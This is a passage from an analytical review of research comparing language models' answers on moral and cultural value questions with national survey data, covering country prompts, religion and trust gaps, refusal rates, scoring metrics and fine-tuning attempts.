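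In other tests, models are also stricter than people about cheating and more lenient about sex. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' ratings of short descriptions of wrongdoing with human ratings from 2015. On average, the models judged unfairness and harm more severely than people did, and disloyalty, disrespect for authority and violations of "sanctity" (which include sexual ones) less severely. The human ratings come from a single study, so they cannot show whether the difference varies by country.

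### Suicide, prostitution and the death penalty

The paper's results and discussion sections differ in emphasis. According to the results, the model was consistently more accepting of these acts than people outside the WEIRD countries, but sometimes more and sometimes less accepting than people in WEIRD countries. According to the discussion, there was no strong distortion along cultural lines, and the two groups of countries overlapped, with WEIRD countries only slightly more accepting on average.

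Both accounts can be true if the model's gap with non-WEIRD countries is consistent but fairly small. The survey data make this plausible for suicide and prostitution, because few people anywhere accept them. Of the 24 countries that King's College London compared, France is the most accepting of suicide, at 19%. Countries also rank differently on prostitution than on homosexuality. Only 6% of Swedes consider prostitution justifiable, compared with 13% of Filipinos, although Swedes are about four times as likely as Filipinos to accept homosexuality.

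The death penalty does not fit the usual liberal pattern either. King's College London's *UK now among most socially liberal of countries* notes that the British are among the most liberal populations on sex and abortion but favour capital punishment more than several comparable countries do. Averaging the three acts may hide larger gaps on each. For example, a model 2 points more lenient than a population on suicide and 2 points stricter on executions would appear to agree with it on average.

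### Political violence

On the other twelve acts, the model's answers mostly varied less between countries than people's did, or followed people's answers to some extent. On political violence, the model's answers varied more than people's. People in nearly every country reject such violence, so their averages are low and close together. GPT-4o-mini was generally more permissive, and in many languages its average was near the middle of the scale.

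The model thus created differences between countries that barely exist in the surveys. Vicario and colleagues suggest that its answers depend on how it interprets "political violence", including the severity and context of the violence. Translations of the phrase may well suggest different acts, from a riot to an assassination. The averages are also ambiguous, because a score of 5 could come from ten moderate answers or from a mix of total rejection and strong approval. With only one item in this group, it is hard to say whether the result would hold for violence more generally.

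### What older models missed about national disagreement

Vicario and colleagues studied the answers a model gives when it is not asked to speak for a country. In several related studies, researchers at Utrecht University named a country and measured what the model predicted about it. A model could do well on the Utrecht test even if its own answers were thoroughly Western.

Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues compared the probabilities that models assigned to pairs of sentences, such as "In the United States abortion is always justifiable" and the same sentence with "never". The score was the log probability of the first sentence minus that of the second, averaged over five pairs of moral terms and two phrasings. A higher score meant the model associated the act more strongly with approval in that country.

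The models were versions of GPT-2, OPT, BLOOM and Qwen with fewer than a billion parameters. They understated disagreement between countries, especially on sex and family. The survey variance on homosexuality was 0.209, while the models' variances ranged from 0.002 for BLOOM to 0.018 for the larger GPT-2. BLOOM and Qwen ranked homosexuality among the subjects on which countries agreed most. The models' scores also did not vary more between countries on the subjects that divided real countries more. The models rated most acts as far more acceptable than people did, with average scores between 0.10 and 0.47, against −0.58 in the WVS. *LLMs as mirrors of societal moral standards* (Meijer, Mohammadi and Bagheri, 2024) had reached similar conclusions with the same small models.

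These results are now mainly of historical interest, and some of the older evidence points the other way. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports, for example, that Google's PaLM leaned towards calling abortion unjustifiable. Its answers were close to American opinion, but more restrictive than Dutch opinion and apparently less restrictive than Nigerian opinion.

The human figures also have a weakness, because Mohammadi and colleagues replaced missing answers with 0 before averaging, although the scale starts at 1. This makes countries look more disapproving than they are, especially where interviewers did not ask the question. For example, King's College London's charts have no Egyptian figure for homosexuality or casual sex. If Mohammadi and colleagues scored such countries as 0 on these questions, they overstated disagreement on sexual subjects, though hardly by enough to explain a variance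 at least eleven times as large as the models'.

### What instruction-tuned models predict

Newer models do better, although it is hard to say by how much. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to models trained to follow instructions. Across all combinations of country and act, the correlation between a model's scores and the survey averages was 0.54 for GPT-3.5, 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.47 for GPT-4o-mini, but only 0.04 for Meta's Llama 3.3, which is much larger than GPT-2. The researchers asked the OpenAI models directly for a rating and scored the others from sentence probabilities, so the difference may come partly from the method.

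Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025), in *EvalMORAAL*, applied both methods to 20 models. For the direct rating, they asked each model in English to recall a country's norms, reason about them and give a number from −1 to 1, then averaged five ratings. Direct ratings matched the surveys better than sentence probabilities did for every model, and the best model, Claude 3 Opus, reached a correlation of 0.90 on the WVS. Llama 3.3 reached 0.75 with direct ratings and 0.66 with sentence probabilities, but it had scored only 0.04 in the earlier study with almost the same probability method. Neither paper explains the difference, so the earlier scores for individual models deserve little weight.

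The table shows how well these models predicted the 13 acts in the Vicario study. It averages the errors that Mohammadi and colleagues published for each act and divides them by the length of the scale, so 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is the largest possible error. The best models are those with a correlation of at least 0.85, and the weakest are those below 0.75.

| Group of acts | Best models | Weakest models |
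|---|---|---|
| Bribery, taxes, fares, benefits | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Suicide, prostitution, death penalty | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Political violence | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The models were somewhat less accurate on sexuality than on cheating, which fits the usual claim, but their largest errors were on political violence. The best models had larger errors on homosexuality and abortion, at about 0.16 each, than on divorce and casual sex, at 0.11. Part of the error on violence may come from the data, because the researchers coded missing answers as the middle of the scale, which makes people look more tolerant of acts that almost everyone rejects.

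The ranking of topics also depends on which models are tested. In the companion study, which included many older models, Mohammadi and colleagues found larger average errors on bribery and tax cheating than on homosexuality, abortion or divorce. Many of those models gave no indication that people condemn cheating.

A correlation of 0.90 does not show that a model captures how countries differ, because the calculation mixes differences between acts with differences between countries. A model that merely rated divorce as more acceptable than bribery in every country would score well. Averaged over all 20 models, the correlation was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the others.

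Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling separated the two kinds of knowledge in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026). They used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies judged 150 everyday scenarios, which combined 15 behaviours, such as laughing or kissing, with ten situations. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating, then compared societies one scenario at a time. The average correlation was only between 0.23 and 0.33, and the predicted differences between societies were less than half the real size. These much newer models still make countries look too similar, though less so than GPT-2 and BLOOM did.

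Surprisingly, the models were relatively good at ranking societies on kissing and flirting but poor on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. They were more accurate on behaviours that people tended to object to as vulgar, even after the researchers allowed for how much societies disagreed about them. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences in vulgarity, which would give models more to learn from. If this extends to homosexuality and casual sex, a model may correctly report that Nigerians and Swedes disagree but still answer as a Swede would when the prompt doesn't mention Nigeria.

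Asking in the local language raised the correlations slightly, by 0.04 to 0.12, in a smaller test with 16 societies. But Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the four models reproduced the real difference between them in either English or Arabic, even though the prompts named the country. Vicario and colleagues gave their model even less information, since the language was the only indication of the country.

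The gap also depends on the date of the survey, more so for sexuality than for cheating. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two other models to estimate how people in 40 countries would answer the ten items of the cultural map. The models placed most countries near their latest surveyed position but tended to be several years behind it. In Britain, the share of people who consider homosexuality justifiable doubled from 33% in 2009 to 66% in 2022, while acceptance of fare dodging has barely changed since 1981. A model with an outdated picture of Britain could therefore be badly wrong about homosexuality and still be right about fare dodging.

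## Religion, gender and trust questions with and without a country named

A model may answer a question about homosexuality as a Swede would and still correctly predict how Nigerians answer it. Researchers can separate a model's own answer from its prediction by asking the same question with and without naming a country in the prompt. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) did this in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* with four large models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. When asked to predict the answer of someone from a particular country, the models came much closer to that country's answers on religion. They improved far less on trust in institutions and on democracy, and on some of those questions they moved further away.

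### One question, four prompts

The researchers picked 101 World Values Survey questions that make sense in any country and to a respondent without a body or a neighbourhood, which ruled out questions about life satisfaction and health. They asked the questions in seven languages for 13 countries: Arabic for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco; English for Britain, Kenya and the United States; Spanish for Argentina, Colombia and Mexico; French for Canada; Hindi for India; Russian for Russia; and Chinese for China. The human answers come only from people who took the survey in the language listed for their country, so "Canada" means Canadians who answered in French.

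Each model received each question in four forms. The first was the question alone. The second began with a statement about the user, such as "I am from Kenya." The third told the model to answer as if it were from Kenya, and the fourth asked how it thought someone from Kenya would answer. All four ended by telling the model to use only the listed options and, if unsure, to choose the one closest to its own view. That last instruction fits poorly with a request to predict someone else's answer, and it may have made some predictions less accurate.

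Wedgwood and colleagues measured the effect of each prompt with an alignment gain:

gain = gap before − gap after

The gap before is the distance between the country's answers and the model's default answer, given in English with no country named. The gap after is the same distance measured with the model's answer to the new prompt. For questions with ordered options, the researchers used the normalised Wasserstein distance. A positive gain means the model's answer moved closer to the country's answers.

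As an invented example, suppose 80% of Kenyans rate the importance of God at 10 and the other 20% rate it at 5. A model might score as follows.

| Prompt | Model's answer | Gap | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 5 | 0.44 | – |
| User is from Kenya | 6 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Answer as if from Kenya | 8 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Predict a Kenyan's answer | 10 | 0.11 | 0.33 |

The last answer is the best available, but it leaves a gap of 0.11 because Kenyans are split between two answers and the model gives only one. When a question divides a population, a single answer cannot reduce the gap to zero.

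### What the country cue changed overall

The table shows each model's average gain over all questions and countries, with its coverage in brackets.

| Model | Question alone, in the local language | User's country | Model's assumed country | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 (99.7%) | 0.007 (96.7%) | 0.031 (96.9%) | 0.073 (96.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 (92.5%) | 0.018 (91.6%) | 0.019 (92.7%) | 0.019 (92.7%) |
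| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 (85.1%) | 0.038 (80.1%) | 0.059 (86.1%) | 0.075 (79.0%) |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 (99.1%) | −0.007 (96.6%) | 0.020 (96.6%) | 0.034 (96.3%) |

Prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which the three country cues gave almost the same results. Even the best results were modest. Prediction reduced GPT-5.4's average gap from 0.343 to 0.270. Its answers moved by 0.261 on average but came only 0.073 closer to the country's, because most of the movement overshot the country's answers or went the wrong way. Claude's answers moved by 0.209 and came only 0.019 closer.

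Translating the questions without naming a country brought the models' answers almost no closer to the national population's. This agrees with Durmus and colleagues' 2023 finding but not with Liu and colleagues' later result. A larger test, *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), put 63 survey questions to ten models in 11 languages. There, too, asking for a country's perspective brought answers closer to that country's than changing the language did, and doing both worked no better than naming the country in English.

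### Religion gains most

Wedgwood and colleagues sorted their questions into seven categories. The next table gives the gains when models predicted the answer. The ranges follow from the researchers' ranking of the categories.

| Category | Questions | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion and science | 10 | 0.187 | 0.175 | 0.187 |
| Economic fairness and work | 13 | 0.111 | 0.130 | below 0.090 |
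| Morality and worldview | 24 | 0.076 | 0 to 0.125 | below 0.090 |
| Public order, corruption, migration and security | 9 | 0 to 0.076 | 0.125 | below 0.090 |
| Gender, equality and social inclusion | 11 | 0 to 0.076 | 0 to 0.125 | 0.090 |
| Democracy and public authority | 20 | 0 to 0.076 | 0 to 0.125 | −0.014 |
| Trust, civic belonging and institutions | 14 | 0 to 0.076 | 0 to 0.125 | −0.022 |

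Religion and science was also Claude's clearest success. GPT-5.4 gained 0.073 overall. If every question counts equally, this means its gains in the four categories without an exact figure average about 0.04, roughly a fifth of its gain on religion and science.

The researchers also grouped questions into ten axes, each running between two poles, such as religious and secular. The religiosity axis includes the importance of God, belief in God, and whether religion is right when it conflicts with science. The gain from prediction on this axis was 0.384 for GPT-5.4, 0.360 for Qwen and 0.266 for Gemini. These figures are higher than those for religion and science partly because the axis leaves out most questions about science and technology, where GPT-5.4 made odd mistakes. For instance, it predicted that Argentines and Colombians would be more optimistic about science than the world average,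 but they are less optimistic.

### From the gain to the starting gap

The gap before a prompt must be at least as large as the gain from it, because the gap after the prompt cannot be less than zero. GPT-5.4's default answers on the religiosity axis were therefore at least 0.384 away from people's answers on average, or about three and a half steps on a ten-point scale.

GPT-5.4's religiosity gap was 0.384, compared with an average starting gap of 0.343 over all questions. The religiosity figure is the distance between the model's answer and the country's mean, while the overall figure uses the whole distribution of answers. The distance to a mean is never larger than the Wasserstein distance to the distribution behind it, so the religiosity gap would also be at least 0.384 on the overall measure. GPT-5.4 was therefore further from people on religion than on the questionnaire as a whole.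 The same holds for Qwen, with at least 0.360 on religiosity against 0.317 overall. Gemini's minimum of 0.266 on religiosity is below its overall average of 0.366, so these figures don't show whether it was further from people on religion.

A small or negative gain from naming the country does not show that the starting gap was small. Qwen's gain on trust was slightly negative, but its starting gap could have been small, or it could have been large and naming the country did not narrow it. Wedgwood and colleagues report starting gaps for each model and prompt but not for each category, so their results cannot be used to rank religion, gender, trust and the economy by starting gap.

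The results suggest that the gap on religion varies by country. A model gives only one default answer to each question, while Egyptians, Jordanians and Moroccans are far more religious than the world average and the Chinese, British and French-speaking Canadians are far less so. Naming a country tended to move the models towards more traditional answers on religion, which implies that their defaults were too secular for most of these countries. Across all subjects, GPT-5.4's gain from prediction averaged 0.114 for the three Arab countries, 0.093 for India and 0.081 for Russia, but only 0.025 for the United States, 0.018 for Canada and 0.010 for Britain. The researchers think the last three needed less correction.

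Some of this unevenness is bound to appear when countries disagree as much as they do about God. The choice of countries also matters, because eight of the 13 are Kenya, India, and Arab or Latin American countries. A secular model would probably have shown a smaller average gap on religion if the sample had included more countries like Sweden and Japan.

### Gender roles and authority

The gender egalitarianism axis has 12 questions, including whether men have more right than women to a scarce job and whether men make better political leaders. Two of the questions are about homosexuality, so the axis also covers part of the sexuality category in the usual claim.

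Wedgwood and colleagues list gender roles among the subjects on which naming a country helps, though less consistently than on religion. Gender roles were Qwen's second-best category, but ranked behind economic fairness for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 predicted roughly the right pattern, with some errors of degree. It overstated how egalitarian Argentines and Canadians are relative to the world average, and understated how egalitarian the British are.

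Traditional authority is harder to judge. Its axis covers respect for authority, obedience in children, the duty to have children, and approval of a strong leader or army rule. The researchers list it neither among the largest gains nor among the worst failures. They mention that Indians give more authority-oriented answers than people in English-speaking countries, and India is one of the countries where prediction helped most. The list of children's qualities also counts towards religiosity, and the items on strong leaders and army rule also count towards democracy, where models did badly. A single figure for authority would therefore combine questions from an easy subject with questions from a difficult one.

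Naming a country in the prompt may also leave much of a model's default response pattern unchanged. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, all ten models gave fairly neutral answers on most subjects but progressive ones on some, such as social tolerance. Even when prompted with a country's perspective, the models gave answers closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

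### Why trust is harder to correct than religion

GPT-5.4 predicted much more trust in institutions among Indians than they report, and it missed the unusually high trust among Chinese respondents. It also moved several low-trust countries towards the middle. Qwen's predictions for Britain, Canada and the United States were worse overall than its default answers. About a quarter of its answers for these countries improved and about 40% got worse, and many of the errors were on questions about trust, democracy and corruption.

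Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models do well where the differences between countries are "socially legible", or easy to see from outside. For example, it is widely known, and often written, that Jordan is more religious than Britain. A model can learn this and still give secular answers when the prompt doesn't mention Jordan. Its default answers on religion can therefore be far from those of Jordanians but easy to correct by naming the country.

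Naming the country also helps more when countries differ widely. If two countries average 9 and 3 on a ten-point scale and a model answers 6 for both, even a rough idea of which country scores higher can remove most of the three-point error. If they average 6.5 and 5.5, the same idea can reduce the error by half a point at most, and a model that exaggerates the contrast will do worse than before.

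Reported confidence in a government depends on who is in office and on what people are willing to tell an interviewer. Outsiders may also judge a government very differently from its citizens. A model trained mostly on foreign commentary about China could easily predict that Chinese people distrust their institutions. This would account for GPT-5.4's error, but Wedgwood and colleagues did not test this explanation.

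Evidence from Europe at first seems to contradict these findings. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) gave two small open-weight models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, short biographies of real respondents to the European Social Survey and had them answer 42 questions for 30 countries. For each question, Wang correlated Qwen's country averages with the real ones. When the biography contained only gender, age and birth year, the median correlation was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and the name without a biography did just as well. With a full biography, trust in the police, parliament and the legal system was among the best-predicted topics, with correlations close to 0.8.

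The two results are compatible because they use different measures. A correlation can be high if a model puts countries in the right order, even if all its numbers are too high. Averaged over the questions, Wang's estimates were too high for all 30 countries, by between 0.36 points in Finland and 1.40 in Bulgaria. Such errors would lower Wedgwood and colleagues' gain, which depends on the distance between the model's answers and the survey's. Trust is also easier to predict in Europe, because it tends to follow widely reported conditions, and the sample doesn't include India or China. Wang's explanation is close to the idea of legibility, in that the models reproduce what people say publicly about a country better than what its residents say about themselves. Even so, a simple average of neighbouring countries' survey results estimated a country's answers with less than a third of the model's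 error.

Wang also found a correlation of −0.82 on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, meaning that Qwen had ranked European countries in nearly the reverse order. The survey uses 1 for strong agreement and 5 for strong disagreement, but the prompt gave only the numbers, and Qwen apparently took higher numbers to mean more agreement. Naming the country had made the rankings worse on questions with reversed scales. After Wang labeled both ends of the scale in words, naming the country improved the rankings on eight out of ten such questions. A researcher who used only the numbers could easily have mistaken Qwen's misreading of the scale for an error about tolerance in Europe.

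### Refusals in Arabic, Russian and Hindi

Gemini has the highest average gain from prediction, at 0.075, just ahead of GPT-5.4's 0.073. But Gemini's average covers 79.0% of the questions, compared with 96.7% for GPT-5.4.

Missing answers vary by model and language. Gemini refused most often in Arabic, and less often in Russian and Hindi, mainly when the prompt named a country. Claude refused less, but its refusals were also concentrated in Arabic. GPT-5.4 and Qwen hardly refused at all. Gemini's scores for Jordan and Britain are therefore based on different sets of questions, which may explain part of the difference between them. For the three Arab countries, Gemini has the highest average gain of the four models, at 0.121, compared with 0.114 for GPT-5.4. This small lead is not evidence of greater ability if Gemini mostly refused questions that were hard to predict, but if it refused those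 on religion or sexuality, where a correction is easier, its ability is probably greater than the score suggests.

The scoring rules can increase such losses. Some survey questions are lists, such as the 11 qualities that children might learn at home, and the main score drops the whole list if the reply to any one part is unusable. The list of children's qualities counts towards both religiosity and authority.

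Models designed for particular languages did not solve the problem. Wedgwood and colleagues tested Jais-2-8B for Arabic, YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B for Russian and Airavata for Hindi. When Jais predicted the answers of people in the three Arab countries, its responses moved away from theirs, with a gain of −0.022, and it had lower coverage than GPT-5.4. Airavata's gain for India was 0.031, about the same as Claude's. YandexGPT did slightly better than GPT-5.4 when answering as a Russian (0.020 against 0.012) but much worse when predicting a Russian's answer. Because these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, the comparison provides little evidence about the value of training on local text.

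### Countries that a cue helps and countries it harms

Results for particular countries can also get worse even when the average improves. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) compared two prompts across 12 models, including GPT-5.4, using 35 WVS questions and ten countries and territories. One prompt asked for the answer of a typical human, and the other for that of a typical person from a named country. The table shows the average normalised difference between the models' answers and people's mean answers for some of these countries and territories.

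| Country | Typical human | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.124 | 0.117 |
| Iceland | 0.125 | 0.157 |
| Sweden | 0.129 | 0.138 |
| Ghana | 0.210 | 0.174 |
| Jordan | 0.213 | 0.170 |
| All ten | 0.164 | 0.154 |

Naming the country reduced the average gap only slightly, but it reduced the cultural skew considerably, with the difference between the best- and worst-matched countries falling from 0.089 to 0.057. Part of that fall occurred because the models matched Iceland and Sweden less well when those countries were named.

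Abels and colleagues also tried more than a dozen wordings of the country prompt, including a request to predict the answer, and found only modest differences. In Wedgwood and colleagues' test, however, GPT-5.4 gained more than twice as much from predicting as from role-play. Different scoring methods could explain the discrepancy. Abels and colleagues calculated an average answer from the probabilities the model gave to each option, so a small change of wording could shift the average without changing the model's top choice. Wedgwood and colleagues scored a single reply, so a change of wording affected the score only if the model chose a different option.

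The models matched national populations much more closely when they were given more than a country's name. Abels and colleagues described individual respondents by their answers to the ten questions behind the cultural map, then averaged the model's replies over many such people. The average gap fell to 0.108, and Jordan's fell to 0.125, about the same as Britain's when no country was named. This method needs survey data from the country, so it cannot replace a survey there, but the result suggests that the models lacked information about people's values more than the ability to apply it.

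### The importance of God in China, Slovakia and the United States

The figures for religion so far are averages over several questions. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* looks closely at just one, the importance of God, in three countries. The researchers skipped questions about homosexuality and abortion because they feared the models would refuse to answer. If researchers regularly avoid such questions, evidence about religion will build up faster than evidence about sexuality.

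The Chinese average is 2.8 out of 10, and 52% of Chinese respondents choose 1. Slovaks average 6.4, close to the American 6.7. Slovakia stood in for Poland, which did not take part in that wave of the survey. The researchers divided each population by sex, age group and level of education and kept the 63 groups with at least ten respondents. They then had Google's Gemma3-12B, the Polish model Bielik-11B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B each answer 100 times as a member of each group.

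The table shows the average Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and people's. The last two rows give the distances after further training, combining the published changes for the groups used in training with those for all other groups.

| Model | China | Slovakia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Bielik-11B | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |
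| Bielik-11B, further trained | 0.250 | 0.217 | 0.277 |
| Qwen3-4B, further trained | 0.520 | 0.285 | 0.301 |

No model was closest to its developer's own country, and the Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, was furthest from the Chinese. It answered 7 or 8 on the question about God for most groups, including Chinese ones. A model's answers can be either less or more religious than a population's. GPT-5.4's default answers were less religious than those of Jordanians, while Qwen3-4B's were far more religious than those of Chinese people. The researchers suspect that human raters, whose preferences shape a model late in training, see a moderately positive answer about God as safer than a very low one. This remains a guess because they did not compare versions of Qwen from before and after that stage.

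Bielik's answers did vary by country. It chose 1 or 2 for Chinese groups and mostly 5 to 8 for the others, but it did not reproduce the large share of Americans who answer 10. Among American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 37% choose 10, while Bielik chose 5 about 90% of the time when asked to speak for them.

The paper describes Gemma as answering 7 for nearly every group in all three countries. A model that always answers 7 would be at least 0.47 away from a population with an average of 2.8, but the published distance for China is 0.199. Either Gemma gave much lower answers for Chinese groups than the paper describes, or the published distance is wrong.

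### Training on survey answers

The researchers then tried to correct Bielik and Qwen by training each a little further on the five groups it had matched worst, which were all American for Bielik and all Chinese for Qwen. They used each group's most common answers to about 200 other WVS questions, none of them about religion.

Bielik improved on all five groups, by 17% on average, although the training included no religious questions. But its answers moved up the scale for other countries too. They moved further from 20 of the 23 Chinese groups and closer to 20 of the 23 Slovak groups, because Slovaks are about as religious as Americans. Before the training, the five groups Bielik matched worst were all American. Afterwards they were all Chinese, and four of them were aged 65 or over. The average distances for each country became more alike but slightly larger overall, so by the definitions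 used here Bielik had less cultural skew but a bigger average gap.

The attempt failed outright with Qwen, whose answers also moved up the scale, towards the Americans and away from the Chinese groups that the training was meant to help. The researchers point out that Qwen is much smaller than Bielik and started further off. Two models and a single question are too few to show which of these differences mattered.

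Training of this kind may also make a country's simulated population too uniform. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, trained models on answers to 15 WVS questions from 12 countries and tested them on six other questions, including whether men make better political leaders, whether homosexuality is justifiable, and confidence in churches and in the government. Training raised the accuracy of the best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, from 49.7% to 57.9%, but reduced the standard deviation of its answers from 64% to 50% of the human figure. The model kept between 70% and 87% of the human spread in WEIRD countries but only 11% in Nigeria, where nearly all its simulated respondents gave the same answer to a given question. A rule that always picked each country's most common answer would have produced no spread but scored 63.2%, better than any of the models.

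## Whether economic and factual questions show smaller gaps

The evidence does not support the usual claim that models are closer to people on economic and factual questions than on religion or sex. In tests that compare topics, models predict people's economic views no better than their religious ones, and often worse, although the scoring methods explain part of the difference. It is harder to say whether the economic gap varies less between countries, because few researchers have published results by both country and topic.

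### Wealth and accuracy in 59 countries

Jian and colleagues, whose index of skew appeared earlier, ran the broadest test. They used 160 WVS questions asked in all 59 countries, drawn from 11 of the survey's subject categories, or dimensions, including economic, religious and ethical values. Nine open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and GLM families, all now old, answered the questions as members of 2,420 population groups. Each group combined a country with two other traits, such as sex and age.

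The researchers measured accuracy as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence. They averaged each model's accuracy within each dimension and then across the 11 dimensions, so the four religious questions together count as much as the 42 on social values. Average accuracy ranged from 0.538 for Qwen2.5-3B to 0.739 for GLM-4-9B. The published spread for GLM-4-9B implies an accuracy of about 0.80 for its best-matched country and 0.66 for its worst.

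Accuracy was highest for Australia, North America and Europe, and low for Middle Eastern countries such as Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. Most models were more accurate for countries with a higher GDP per person, most clearly GLM-4-9B. But accuracy also rose with internet use, government ratings and individualism, which all tend to be higher in richer countries, so the correlations can't show that wealth itself makes a country easier to simulate.

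Jian and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on too little text from poorer countries. In one experiment that fits this explanation, they gave the models each group's real answers to three related questions before asking the target question. With one way of choosing the related questions, GLM-4-9B's index of skew fell from 0.049 to 0.026, and lower-income countries gained the most. Further training on human or AI preference ratings, which developers use to make chatbots more helpful, did not consistently improve accuracy or evenness.

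The skew also appeared on questions that have little to do with religion or sex. About 60% of Americans and over 95% of Iraqis say they trust their family completely. GLM-4-9B estimated around 40% for both, about 20 points too low for Americans and 55 too low for Iraqis. When forced to choose between freedom and security, 90% of Jordanians choose security. Qwen2.5-72B, answering as Jordanians, gave freedom a probability of 100% in English but gave security a probability of 79.2% in Arabic. The researchers picked both questions as illustrations, so these results do not show how common such errors are.

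A second test, on other subjects, had similar results. Its 270 questions covered the environment, health, gender and national identity, and came from the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), a survey whose theme changes each year. The index of skew averaged 0.040 across the nine models, compared with 0.044 on the WVS questions. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the second test covered 20 countries, more than half of them European.

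### Leaving out one dimension at a time

Jian and colleagues did not publish accuracy by dimension, and they acknowledge that the overall score may hide differences between dimensions. To check whether a single dimension was behind their results, they dropped each one in turn, recalculated every country's accuracy from the other ten, and compared the new country ranking with the original. The average correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.939 to 0.983 across models, so Egypt's low accuracy, for example, is unlikely to come from religion alone.

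Gaps could still differ a great deal between dimensions. Let A be a country's average accuracy over all 11 dimensions and A_d its accuracy on the one that the researchers drop. Then

new average = A + (A − A_d) / 10

The test can rule out a subject that creates the whole ranking, but it can easily miss one on which the skew is unusually large. Suppose a model's accuracy on religion is 0.2 below its overall accuracy for every country. Dropping religion then raises every country's average by 0.02 and leaves the ranking unchanged. If instead only Jordan has a deficit on religion, of 0.3, its average rises by 0.03, about a fifth of the difference between GLM-4-9B's best and worst countries. Jordan might overtake a few others, but a correlation across 59 countries would hardly change.

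The index of skew was less stable than the ranking. Depending on which dimension the researchers dropped, it varied by 0.0053 for the steadiest model and 0.0298 for the least steady. The larger figure is more than the index for ChatGLM3-6B, the most even-handed model, and over half of the highest index in the test, although the researchers describe the variation as limited. For at least one model, some subject has a large effect on how unequal the countries look, but readers can't tell which one from the published range.

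The choice of weights also affects the results. Economic values make up 9% of a country's score when every dimension counts equally, but less than 4% when every question counts equally. The share of social values rises from 9% to 26% under the same change. Countries ranked much the same under both systems (correlation 0.935), but the ranking of models by skew changed far more (correlation 0.567). A claim that one model is more even-handed than another may therefore depend on how many questions the survey has on each subject.

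### Long scales, short scales and small samples

Even if accuracies for each dimension were available, they would be hard to compare because the dimensions differ in size and in the number of answer options, as the table shows.

| Dimension | Questions | Average number of options |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical values | 12 | 10.0 |
| Economic values | 6 | 8.8 |
| Political culture | 19 | 7.6 |
| Religious values | 4 | 5.5 |
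| Trust and organisations | 31 | 3.6 |
| Social values | 42 | 3.2 |
| Security | 5 | 3.2 |

The economic average is consistent with five questions on ten-point scales and one with three options. The questions on homosexuality and abortion are grouped under ethical values, where every question uses a ten-point scale. Most questions on gender roles are grouped under social values and have four or five options at most.

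The number of answer options affects a divergence score even when nothing else changes. For example, if a country's people divide evenly among all the options on a question and a model always picks the same one, the score depends on how many options there are.

| Options | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Accuracy (1 − divergence) | People whose answer the model matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 33% |
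| 4 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 10% |

The model's answer is equally uninformative in every row, but its accuracy is more than twice as high on the three-option question as on the ten-option one.

Near misses have a similar effect. If everyone in a country answers 8 out of 10 and a model answers 9, the divergence is 1, the highest possible. If the researcher first sorts the answers into low, middle and high, both count as high and the divergence is 0. Merging options can reduce a divergence but never increase it.

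When gaps are measured by divergence, models will therefore tend to look worse on economics than on gender roles, regardless of what they have learned about either. They will also tend to look worse on homosexuality than on gender roles, although both subjects are usually said to have large gaps.

Small samples widen the difference between long and short scales. Jian and colleagues kept groups with as few as 11 respondents. If a question's options are all equally popular, 11 people drawn at random will rarely divide evenly among them. A model that gives each option the right probability will therefore still have an average divergence of about 0.21 with ten options and about 0.04 with three. The problem shrinks quickly in larger groups. It probably does not explain the ranking of countries, because the researchers found no consistent link between accuracy and how much a country's groups differed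 from one another.

A single question also has more effect on the average of a dimension with few questions. If a poor translation lowers the accuracy on one question by 0.4, the average falls by 0.1 for religion, 0.07 for economics and only 0.01 for social values.

### Religion, gender roles, inequality and work

A fairer comparison would subtract the score a model could get by guessing on each subject from its actual score. This is possible with the results in *SocioBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which covers ten ISSP themes from 2012 to 2021. *SocioBench* gave each model a real respondent's profile, including age, education and occupation, and asked the model to answer as that person. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the respondent's own. The main test used 500 respondents for each theme, drawn from 25 to 39 countries.

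GPT-4o, the best-known of the 14 models, was correct 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.1% for random guessing. The table covers the five themes most relevant to the usual claim. Its last two columns show how many percentage points GPT-4o and the average model scored above random guessing.

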